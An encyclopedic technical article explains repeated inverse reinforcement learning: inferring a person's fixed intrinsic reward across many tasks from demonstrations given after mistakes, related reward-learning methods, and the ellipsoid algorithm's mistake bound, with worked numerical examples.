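# Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

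## Learning rewards from behaviour, and why one environment is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function of a person or other agent from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed a version of the inverse problem in which a program acts for the same person in one task after another, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the program's own was clearly worse. The motivation for the repeated version is that a great many reward functions fit the behaviour seen in a single environment.

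People are often better at doing a task than at explaining what makes it well done. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, distance to the next car, pedestrian safety and the nuisance of changing lanes, and a hand-written reward would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could write down those weights.

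A second attraction of learning a reward is that it can be reused in a new environment, whereas copied behaviour suits the environment where the learner copied it. Abbeel and Ng describe reinforcement learning as resting on the idea that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Given the reward, the learner can compute the best behaviour in the new environment, and the result should be what the person would have done there. The difficulty is that a reward inferred in one environment may not give the right behaviour in another.

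### Policies, values and state occupancy

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.) It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The environment, E, is everything in the MDP except the reward function.

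A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted:

V = (1 − γ) · average of [ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state after the first move, s₂ the state after the second, and so on. Amin and colleagues count the reward on arrival, so the starting state adds nothing to the value. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value.

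With those weights, we can also compute the sum by state instead of by time step. For each state, we add up the weights of all the steps the policy spends there. These totals form the policy's state occupancy, a vector η of discounted shares of time. Multiplying each state's reward by its share and adding the results gives the policy's value, which is the dot product of reward and occupancy, V = r · η.

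Suppose there are two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, and at every step it can stay or switch. With γ = 0.5, the weights of successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always switches is in B after the first move, in A after the second, and in B after the third. B therefore gets 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 of the weight, and A gets the other third.

| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Value if r(A) = 0.3 and r(B) = 0.9 |
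|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Switch at every step | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.7 |
| Move to B and stay there | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The middle value is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, and adding up the discounted rewards step by step gives the same number. Two policies with the same occupancy have the same value under any reward, and much of what follows depends on this.

### Learning from a fixed set of demonstrations

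*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the classical problem as finding the reward that best explains the behaviour of an expert, the field's word for whoever demonstrates. The learner knows the environment and receives either the expert's whole policy or a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states the expert visited and the actions it took there. This material is collected beforehand, without regard to what the learner would have done.

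Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by characterising every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Write P for the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the expert's policy, Pₐ for the matrix when it takes action a in every state, and I for the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 in every component.

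The factor (I − γP)⁻¹ r gives, for each state, the expected discounted reward from there onwards if the agent follows the expert's policy. Multiplying it by P gives the expected reward after one more of the expert's moves, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the expected reward if the agent instead takes action a once and then returns to the expert's policy. The condition therefore means that no single deviation from the expert's policy increases the agent's expected reward.

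These constraints are linear in r. In the two-state example, if the expert moves to B and stays there, they reduce to one inequality, r(B) ≥ r(A). The rewards (0.3, 0.9), (0, 1) and (−1, 0.2) all satisfy it, and so does (0, 0).

To choose among the remaining reward functions, Ng and Russell proposed what they called natural heuristics. They favoured the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, and subtracted a penalty for large rewards. The penalty leaves only a few states with any reward, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Linear programming solves this problem efficiently and returns a single reward function for which the observed policy is optimal, but that function is not guaranteed to be the expert's.

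Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of a state, such as "in the middle lane" or "has just hit another car", with unknown weights w. Each policy has a vector μ of feature expectations, which holds the expected discounted total of each feature, and the policy's value is w · μ. (If every state has its own feature, μ is again the state occupancy, apart from the scaling and the convention about the first step.) If a learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing the true weights.

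Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly compares the expert with a growing collection of policies. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until that margin is ε or less. Some mixture of the collected policies, where the agent draws one at random at the start and sticks to it, then matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithm. The number of demonstrated trajectories needed also depends on the number of features, but not on the number of states. They acknowledge that the method may not recover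 the expert's reward.

Many mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principled way to choose between them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's feature expectations and favours no path more than the match requires. Under this distribution, a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The method returns reward weights and a single randomised policy, and has the same performance guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's.

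### What one maze leaves open

Some of the ambiguity in IRL comes only from the baseline and scale of the reward. Adding the same amount to every state's reward changes no decision, and neither does doubling every reward, provided the agent pursues this reward alone. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars. The all-zero reward is a separate problem because it makes every policy optimal. It fits any behaviour, so further observation cannot exclude it. Amin and Singh set it aside, which is reasonable because people who study an agent's behaviour usually believe that the agent has a goal.

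When there are only two states, A and B, every reward that explains a move from A to B ranks B above A, apart from constant rewards. An agent pursuing any of these non-constant rewards would make the same choices in any other environment with those two states. In larger environments, rewards that explain the same behaviour can lead to different choices elsewhere, which Amin and Singh illustrate with a maze.

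The maze is a grid of squares with some walls. An agent can move in four directions or stay put, and from every starting square it takes a shortest path to a square marked x, where it stops. The obvious explanation is that only x carries a reward. But a second square, y, may carry a smaller reward, too small to hold the agent there or draw it into a detour. The reward at y would then affect the agent's path only when several paths to x are equally short and one of them runs through y, in which case the agent would take that one. An agent that cares only about x might take the same path by chance. Both reward functions satisfy all of Ng and Russell's constraints, and the demonstration cannot distinguish them, even if it records the policy for every square.

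While the learner stays in this maze, it doesn't need to know which explanation is correct. If it copies the demonstrated policy, it has the same occupancy as the expert, and therefore the same value under both explanations and any other. Amin and colleagues make the same observation about a task that never changes, where the learner can mimic one demonstration forever and the person never has to step in again. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds without knowledge of the reward, because it compares the two policies in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

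In another of Amin and Singh's mazes, where the walls are in different places, the agent heads for y whenever y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. This choice puts a lower bound on y's reward relative to x's. Arriving at a square after n steps and staying there is worth γⁿ⁻¹ times the square's reward. Amin and Singh's simulations use γ = 0.8. Ignoring any rewards collected on the way, an agent that prefers y at four steps to x at eleven must value y at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times as much as x.

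The same arithmetic shows how much value a wrong guess loses. Suppose x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.3. In the first maze the expert would walk past y provided that x was no more than six steps further on, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. A learner that inferred "only x matters" would have fitted the demonstration perfectly. In the new maze, y is four steps away and x is eleven. The expert goes to y and gets 0.8³ × 0.3, or about 0.15. The learner goes to x and gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which is around 30 per cent less. The two reward functions differ on only one square, so counting the squares where they differ would hardly have predicted this loss. Arora and Doshi recommend judging an inferred reward by the value its policy loses under the true reward, and they note that two rewards can agree almost everywhere and still produce very different behaviour.

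Better rules for picking a reward do not remove the problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations the feasible set, and distinguish three ways to use it in a new environment. The learner can pick any reward from the set, guard against the worst one, or aim to do well on average over the set, which is the option they favour. All three are sensible ways to act under uncertainty, but in the maze the learner would still not know about y. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect some ambiguity to persist everywhere except possibly in very narrow domains, since there can be more than one reason for doing the same thing.

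The harm this ambiguity does depends on how much the new environment differs from the old one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which a reward inferred from one expert still works after small changes to the transition probabilities. Amin and colleagues grant that heuristic choices of reward have led to successful applications. At the other extreme, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers rewards that depend on which state follows which action. Within one environment, only the average reward over the possible next states affects an agent's choices. If the transition probabilities change in enough states, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Attaching rewards to states alone,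 as Amin and colleagues do, leaves much less room for that failure, but it does not solve the problem in the maze example.

Watching the same expert in other environments does help, because each one adds its own linear constraints and the reward must satisfy all of them. However, the second environment has to differ from the first in the right way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case with two states, one of which the expert wants to be in. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes next, so every reward fits the expert's behaviour, including the expert's own reward with its sign reversed. In the second, actions have almost no effect, and the reversed reward still fits nearly perfectly. In a third, where actions do matter, a learner with the reversed reward steers away from the state the expert wants. Perfect knowledge of the expert's policies in the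 first two environments would have ruled out the reversed reward, but a finite number of demonstrations may not be enough to do so.

One way to get informative environments is to let the learner choose them. In Amin and Singh (2016), the learner chooses the next maze. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) still starts from the premise that IRL is ill-posed in a single environment, and has the learner choose the transition probabilities under which the expert demonstrates next. This suits a laboratory, where moving a wall or changing an object's friction is easier than collecting another demonstration.

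Learning from demonstrations in tasks chosen to be informative suits a working day rather badly. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a person gets coffee, drives to work and deals with colleagues, with the same concern for health, money and the law throughout. Nobody arranges these tasks to be informative, and a person who had to demonstrate each one might as well do without the assistant. An alternative is for the learner to act in whatever task comes next, and for the person to speak up only when it goes wrong.

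## The repeated problem: one person, many tasks, and a demonstration after each mistake

Amin and colleagues built their 2017 paper on an unpublished 2016 study by Amin and Singh. In that study, the learner could make no mistakes because it only chose environments and watched the expert, who pursued the same reward throughout. Amin and colleagues instead had the learner perform the tasks, gave each task its own goal, and counted the learner's mistakes.

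Part of the motivation came from AI safety. In a longer abstract of the paper, Amin and colleagues write that detailed goals for an AI agent take a lot of tedious work to specify, but abstract goals leave room for behaviour that nobody wanted, which they call a surprise. They look for an agent that surprises its user as rarely as possible. They observe that safety articles on badly specified rewards mostly discussed broad ethical concerns and research directions, whereas they wanted to analyse one particular remedy mathematically.

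### The two parts of the reward

A task is a pair (E, R), where E is the environment and R is the task reward, which represents the goal of that particular task. The person wants to maximise θ* + R. The intrinsic reward, θ*, represents the person's safety concerns and general preferences, and is the same in every task.

One reviewer found the example of a person's working day too broad and asked for a crisper one. The published paper also includes a smaller example, a self-driving car parallel parking. R rewards the car for getting parked, which is fairly easy to write down. θ* represents the principles of good driving, such as courtesy to pedestrians and other vehicles, which are hard to spell out. A car that optimised only R might park but box in the cars around it.

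Some invented numbers show how the two parts of the reward interact. Suppose the car can park on its first move in a tight space, where it would box someone in, or on its fourth move in a roomy one. The task reward is 1 while the car is parked in either space and 0 while it is on the street. The intrinsic reward is −0.5 for the tight space and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9.

| Policy | Share on the street | Share in the tight space | Share in the roomy space | Value under R alone | Value under θ* + R |
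|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tight space | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drive on to the roomy space | 0.271 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

Under R alone, the tight space is better because the car gets there sooner. The person would drive on because θ* includes a penalty of 0.5 for parking there. If the penalty were 0.25, the tight space would be worth 0.75, and the person would take it too. So the size of θ* matters here, though it doesn't when an agent pursues only θ*.

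The learner knows R and everything about the environment, including the transition probabilities. The states, actions and discount factor stay fixed from task to task, while the starting distribution, transition probabilities and R may change. All the learner knows about θ* is that it lies in some set Θ₀. The least informative Θ₀ contains every vector with entries between −1 and 1. The learner does not need to assume that some members of the set are more likely than others. Amin and colleagues assume that the person cannot state θ* directly, but can judge the learner's behaviour and show the best behaviour in any task.

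R may also be zero in every task, which makes the problem ordinary IRL across several environments. Most of the paper's results still hold in this case.

### One round of the protocol

Each task goes through the same steps:

1. The learner receives the task (E, R).
2. It proposes a policy.
3. The person compares the policy's value with that of their own best policy, and approves it if the loss is no more than the tolerance, ε.
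4. If the loss is greater than ε, the task counts as a mistake, and the person reveals the state occupancy of the optimal policy.

Writing η for the occupancy of the learner's policy and η* for that of the optimal one, the loss is

loss = (θ* + R) · (η* − η).

A car that proposes the tight space loses 0.729 − 0.5 = 0.229. If ε is 0.1, the person rejects the proposal and reveals the second row of shares in the table. If ε is 0.25, the person accepts it, and the car can keep boxing people in without ever making a mistake under the definition.

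The person's verdict is only a yes or a no, and the learner never finds out how large the loss was. Amin and colleagues ask for the occupancy, and not for the whole policy, because a policy also specifies what to do in states that the person would never reach, and a demonstration can hardly show that. (A later part of the paper replaces the occupancy with sample trajectories.)

After a rejection, the learner knows that the demonstrated policy beats its own by more than ε. In the parking example, if the learner already knew that the street and the roomy space had an intrinsic reward of 0, it could conclude that the tight space's reward was below −0.371, but not whether it was −0.4 or −0.9. Approval is less informative because the learner doesn't find out which policy was best.

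### Who chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues study two versions of the problem. In one, the learner chooses the environment and task reward for each task, and the person demonstrates the optimal behaviour every time. The aim is to recover θ* from as few demonstrations as possible. This version extends Amin and Singh's work by letting the learner choose the task reward as well.

In the other version, which uses the protocol above, "nature" chooses the tasks. Nature stands for whatever comes up in the person's life, but the analysis allows it to be an adversary that picks each task to make the learner fail, based on everything the learner has done so far. A mistake bound that holds against such an adversary holds for any sequence of tasks, so it doesn't depend on future tasks resembling past ones.

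An adversary can keep θ* hidden by repeating the same task, but then the learner makes no more mistakes. To cause another mistake, the adversary has to set a task in which the learner's current estimate of θ* leads to the wrong behaviour, and the demonstration that follows gives the learner new information about θ*. It may therefore be possible to limit the number of mistakes even if the learner never recovers θ*.

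### Policies as vectors

The loss depends on a policy only through its occupancy. So, for counting mistakes, an environment is a set of vectors, one for each policy, and the learner must pick the vector x that maximizes (θ* + R) · x.

Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change which policy is best, so Amin and colleagues fix the intrinsic reward of one reference state at 0, subtract that state's task reward from the task rewards of all the others, and drop the state from the vectors. Each policy's vector then has d entries, where d is the number of states minus one, and its ℓ1 norm (the sum of the entries' absolute values) is at most 1. No entry of θ* exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the intrinsic part of any policy's value lies between −1 and 1. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 is therefore a twentieth of the widest possible gap between two policies' intrinsic values.

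The collection of vectors can be very large, since twenty states with four actions each allow 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion. But the mistake bound that Amin and colleagues prove depends on d, not on the number of vectors. The learner also doesn't have to list the vectors, because finding the best policy for a guessed θ* plus a known R is an ordinary planning problem that standard methods solve without enumerating policies.

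The paper calls this abstract version a linear bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees its payoff. The problem is linear if the payoff is the dot product of the action's known features and an unknown vector. In Amin and colleagues' version, the learner sees the best action after each mistake and never sees a payoff.

In the parking example, an ordinary bandit learner that took the tight space would observe a payoff of 0.5 and subtract the task reward of 1 to find that the intrinsic reward there was −0.5. It would learn nothing about the roomy space. The learner in the repeated problem finds out that the roomy space is the best choice, but this gives it only an inequality that the intrinsic rewards must satisfy.

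Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) studied a closely related problem in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*. A map service recommends a route without knowing how the user weighs travel time against traffic, distance or the number of turns, and then observes which route the user took. Well-known algorithms for linear bandits do not apply, because they need estimates of the payoffs, and the user's choice of route does not provide any. Gollapudi and colleagues' learner sees the best action in every round, even when its recommendation was good. They also add up all the losses, however small. In Amin and colleagues' problem, losses up to ε do not count as mistakes, so with a tolerance of 0.01 a learner could lose as much as 10 over a thousand tasks without being charged with a mistake.

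### Rewards built from features

With one unknown number per state, d is large in any realistic environment. A car on a grid of 100 by 100 positions has 10,000 states before it has a speed. The remedy is Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of a state's known features, φ(s):

reward in state s = (θ* + R) · φ(s).

θ* and R are now vectors of weights, and d is the number of features. If five features capture everything that matters to the person, d is 5 however many states there are. The vector for a policy becomes the discounted average of the features it encounters, divided by d to keep the ℓ1 norm at 1 or below. (Dividing by d shrinks every loss by the same factor, so a tolerance chosen for the original rewards has to shrink with it.)

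Amin and colleagues present this as a generalisation of the earlier setting. Another reviewer wondered whether it was more of a constraint, because two states with the same features must now have the same reward. Both descriptions are fair. Giving every state its own feature recovers the original problem. In practice, though, there are usually fewer features than states, and the person's preferences must then be expressible as weights on those features. The same applies to the goals of the tasks, because R is also a set of weights on these features.

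### Other ways to learn what a task leaves out

The idea that the unstated part of a goal may carry over between tasks slightly predates the 2017 paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested training an agent on many tasks to avoid side effects, because side effects may have more in common across tasks than the main goals do. Several other lines of research start from the same gap between what a person writes down and what they want.

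*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The two act in the same environment and watch each other. Because they share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot, and the best way to teach may differ from the best way to do the task.

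In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the human's most efficient choice is two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, while one of each is worth 1. But if the robot began with every value of θ equally likely and assumes that the human is being efficient, it will infer that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot correctly infers that it should make 50 of each, the human's items are worth 0.04 less but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

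Repeated IRL doesn't use hints. The person demonstrates the best behavior for the current task, and only when the learner has made a mistake on it. The learner also doesn't need the prior probabilities that the cooperative IRL game requires. Amin and colleagues point out that cooperative IRL deals with a single environment, where the ambiguity about rewards remains, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

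**Inverse reward design.** In repeated IRL the task reward is incomplete but correct as far as it goes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environments she had in mind. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, which she never thought about. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so the robot should consider that this may be the reward she wants and, if it plans cautiously, go round the lava.

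A learner in the repeated problem has no such built-in caution. If its current guess about θ* implies that lava is harmless, it will propose driving through it, then learn from the person's demonstration that it should not. The harm depends on whether the person checks the proposal before the robot carries it out, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

The learner can handle one kind of error in R, in which the designer's task rewards are all wrong by the same vector b. Since θ* + R = (θ* − b) + (R + b), the learner can treat θ* − b as the intrinsic reward and behave correctly, as long as that vector is in Θ₀. If the error varies from task to task, no single vector can correct for it.

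**Shared safety constraints.** A third group of methods looks for rules that hold in every task. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed this problem with the example of an autonomous vehicle that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The learner knows each task's reward, as in the repeated problem. It looks for behaviour that would have earned a higher reward than the expert's did, and infers that the expert avoided it because it was forbidden. With a single task, this tends to forbid everything the expert did not do, and demonstrations from several tasks narrow the constraint.

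Kim and colleagues say their setting differs from Amin and colleagues' in that their learner works from a fixed set of demonstrations and doesn't need to choose tasks or query the expert. A large task reward also has different effects in the two settings. Kim and colleagues weight the constraint separately in each task, as heavily as needed to keep the learner within it. In Amin and colleagues' setting, θ* has the same weight in every task, so if breaking a plate has a reward of −0.5 under θ* and a task adds 0.7 for breaking it, the learner will break the plate.

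Whether that is a defect depends on the preference. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) also add an unknown shared reward to a known task reward, as Amin and colleagues do, but they learn the shared reward from a fixed set of demonstrations. They argue that a penalty is more general than a constraint. For example, a robot should avoid wasting electricity but still use some. In their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move at a particular speed on every task. New agents trained with a shared reward learned from one task reached 82 to 93 per cent of the target speed on that task, but 20 to 50 per cent on other tasks. Knowing the task reward R is therefore not enough on its own to separate the shared reward from behaviour specific to one task.

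In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), Lindner, Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner knows the task rewards. They build a set of safe behaviours by mixing the demonstrated ones. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to such mixtures may do very badly on a new task.

Constraints learned this way can also fail when the dynamics change. Suppose a learner watches an expert drive through a forest without hitting trees. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that the learner infers all the states from which the expert could no longer have avoided a crash, a larger region than the trees themselves. This region depends on the expert's brakes as well as on the trees, so it would be wrong for a car that stops faster. The repeated problem lets transition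 probabilities change between tasks and keeps them separate from θ*, so a learner with the right θ* could plan afresh for the new car.

Research on constraints has mostly used demonstrations collected in advance. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts Kim and colleagues' multi-task method. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) again assumes observable rewards and a given set of safe trajectories.

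### When the preference depends on the task

All of the repeated problem's guarantees depend on θ* staying the same. If a person wants an ambulance to go fast and a bus to go gently, it seems that their attitude to speed depends on the task and that no single θ* could express it.

Separating intrinsic rewards from task rewards can often account for preferences that seem to change between tasks. Suppose driving slowly has a reward of 0, and driving fast has an intrinsic reward of −0.4 because it is dangerous in any vehicle. If the task reward for driving fast is 0.7 for the ambulance, where minutes matter, and 0.1 for the bus, the totals are 0.3 and −0.3, so the ambulance should drive fast and the bus slowly. The person dislikes speed equally in both tasks, and only its benefit differs, which belongs in the task reward R. However, someone has to set those task rewards roughly right, which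 is harder than specifying a simple goal such as parking the car.

The problem is worse if the dislike itself varies. Suppose speed has an intrinsic reward of −0.4 on a bus, where passengers are standing, and −0.1 in an ambulance, which other traffic makes way for, and the task reward for speed is 0.25 in both. The totals are −0.15 and 0.15, so the bus should go slowly and the ambulance fast. If the states record only the speed, the two tasks look identical to the learner, and it will drive both vehicles the same way whatever its guess about θ*. With ε at 0.1, the wrong speed is a mistake in either vehicle. If the two vehicles alternate, a learner that changes its guess only after a mistake will keep making at least one mistake in every two tasks forever.

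One repair is to make the vehicle part of the state. "Fast in a bus" and "fast in an ambulance" then have separate entries in θ*, and θ* is constant again. This always works, but each new kind of vehicle adds unknown entries to θ*, and a demonstration on the bus no longer helps the learner with the ambulance. In the extreme case, every task would have its own states, and nothing learned in one task would carry over to another.

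A better repair, when possible, is to find a feature whose weight is constant. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that context often changes how much a feature matters while the underlying preference stays the same. A robot should keep away from a hot stove and can ignore a cold one, but the person's concern for safety is the same in both cases. For the two vehicles, the feature might be the risk of injury instead of speed. Amin and colleagues' set-up allows this, because the features of a state can differ from task to task as long as the learner knows them.

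Someone still has to supply the formula that computes risk from speed, passengers and traffic. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn such formulas by showing people two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects a given feature. With simulated users, their method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. In a study with 12 participants, people could answer the questions but differed in how they thought context should matter, so a formula learned from one person may not suit another. Where no such feature can be found, the alternative is a contextual model, in which the reward itself varies with the context.

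## The ellipsoid algorithm and its bound on mistakes

As long as θ* stays the same, anything the learner finds out about it from one mistake remains true in every later task. Amin and colleagues use this in an algorithm that keeps a region of possible values for θ*, acts as though θ* were at the region's centre, and cuts the region through that centre after each mistake. They prove that the algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes in total, where d is the number of unknown entries in θ* and ε is the tolerance.

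In the simplest case, θ* is a single number between −1 and 1, and the learner starts by guessing 0. After each mistake, the demonstration shows whether θ* is higher or lower than the guess, and the learner moves to the midpoint of the remaining interval. After m mistakes, the guess is within 1/2ᵐ of θ*. The reward the learner loses on a task is at most twice the error in its guess, because the vectors of two policies differ by at most 2. With a tolerance of 0.1, a guess within 0.05 of θ* therefore cannot cause a mistake. Five mistakes bring the guess that close, so the learner makes at most five, whatever tasks it faces.

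With several unknowns, a mistake still splits the region in two, but the boundary is now a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Each mistake can add another face to the region, and more faces make a good middle point harder to find. The algorithm avoids this by enclosing the remaining region in an ellipsoid, a stretched and possibly tilted ball. A centre and a matrix describe the ellipsoid completely, however many mistakes came before.

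The Soviet mathematicians Shor, Yudin and Nemirovskii developed the ellipsoid method in the 1970s, according to *The Ellipsoid Algorithm for Linear Programming* (Arora and Brahma, 2005). In 1979 Khachiyan used it for the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Arora and Brahma add that the ellipsoid method is very slow in practice and matters mainly as a theoretical tool.

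The ellipsoid algorithm is usually used to find any point in a convex set. *Ellipsoid algorithm* (Goemans, 2008) describes a subroutine called a separation oracle, which takes the centre of the current ellipsoid and either confirms that it is in the set or returns a half-space that contains the set but not the centre. In repeated IRL, the person's demonstrations supply the half-spaces. But the person never confirms that the centre is right, so the algorithm keeps acting indefinitely, correcting itself when necessary.

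### The algorithm line by line

An ellipsoid with centre c and matrix Q is the set of all θ for which

(θ − c)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (θ − c) ≤ 1.

The square roots of the diagonal entries of Q give the distance that the ellipsoid reaches from its centre along each coordinate. If the learner knows only that every entry of θ* lies between −1 and 1, the possible rewards form a cube, and the smallest ellipsoid around the cube is a ball of radius √d that passes through its corners. The learner therefore starts with c = 0 and with Q equal to d times the identity matrix. It then does the following in each task:

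1. It receives the task reward R and the environment, which determines the vector x of every available policy.
2. It proposes the policy with the highest value of (c + R) · x.
3. If the person approves, it leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.
4. If the person rejects the policy and reveals the vector x* of the optimal one, it computes the difference v = x* − x and keeps the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c) · v ≥ 0.
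5. It replaces that half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and uses the new centre in the next task.

The last step sounds like an optimisation problem in its own right, but it has an exact solution. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, print the formulas, which in the notation used here are

g = Qv / √(vᵀQv)

new c = c + g / (d + 1)

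new Q = d²/(d² − 1) · [ Q − 2/(d + 1) · g gᵀ ].

The vector g leads from the centre to the point of the ellipsoid that lies farthest in the direction v. The new centre is 1/(d + 1) of the way there, so with two unknowns it moves a third of the way to the edge, and with a hundred unknowns about one per cent of the way. (The formula for Q needs d to be at least 2. With one unknown, the learner just halves the interval.)

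Approval rules out rewards under which another policy would have beaten the learner's by more than ε, but the algorithm doesn't use this information. The learner's policy is optimal for the centre, so the centre is never ruled out, and a cut that misses the centre may remove very little.

### Two mistakes in a park

Suppose a delivery robot works in a park with crowds, grass and empty paths. The intrinsic reward is 0 on the empty paths and unknown in crowds and on grass. The person strongly dislikes the robot pushing through crowds and mildly dislikes it wearing out the grass, so the true values of the two unknown rewards are θ* = (−0.8, −0.2). A route's vector gives its discounted shares of time in a crowd and on grass. In this example, ε is 0.1.

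In Task 1 there is no task reward, so R = (0, 0). The robot can take a route that spends half its time in a crowd, (0.5, 0), or one that spends half its time on grass, (0, 0.5). The centre is (0, 0), so the two routes tie, and the robot takes the first. The crowded route is worth −0.4 to the person and the grass route −0.1. The loss of 0.3 counts as a mistake, and the person reveals the grass route.

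The difference between the routes is v = (−0.5, 0.5), so the robot discards every reward under which grass is worse than a crowd. The formulas give g = (−1, 1), and the centre moves to (−1/3, 1/3).

In Task 2 the robot hands out leaflets, and the task reward for time in a crowd is 0.5, so R = (0.5, 0). The robot can spend half its time in a crowd, (0.5, 0), or stay on the empty paths, (0, 0). Adding R to the centre gives (1/6, 1/3), which makes the crowd worth 1/12 and the paths worth 0, so the robot goes into the crowd. For the person, the reward per unit of time there is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, so the route is worth −0.15, and the robot has made a second mistake. Now v = (−0.5, 0) and g = (−4/3, −2/3), and the centre moves to (−7/9, 1/9).

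| Stage | Centre | First row of Q | Second row of Q | Area of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 6.28 |
| After Task 1 | (−1/3, 1/3) | 16/9, 8/9 | 8/9, 16/9 | 4.84 |
| After Task 2 | (−7/9, 1/9) | 64/81, 32/81 | 32/81, 160/81 | 3.72 |

The estimate for grass fell from 1/3 to 1/9 in Task 2, although neither route there crossed any grass. The ellipse was tilted after Task 1 because the robot had learned only about how the two rewards compare, so when the estimate for crowds dropped, the estimate for grass dropped with it.

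If Task 1 comes up again, the robot values the crowded route at about −0.39 and the grassy one at about 0.06, so it takes the grassy one, as the person would. It would also get Task 2 right, since it now values the crowd at about −0.14, though its estimate for grass still has the wrong sign.

Each cut removed half of the ellipse, but the area fell by only 23 per cent because the new ellipse must enclose the whole remaining half and also covers some area outside it. The first cut turned a circle of radius 1.41 into an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.94 perpendicular to the cut and 1.63 parallel to it. Some of the added area consists of rewards that the robot had already excluded. For instance, the reward (−0.5, −0.9) makes grass worse than a crowd, which Task 1 ruled out, but it lies inside the ellipse after Task 2.

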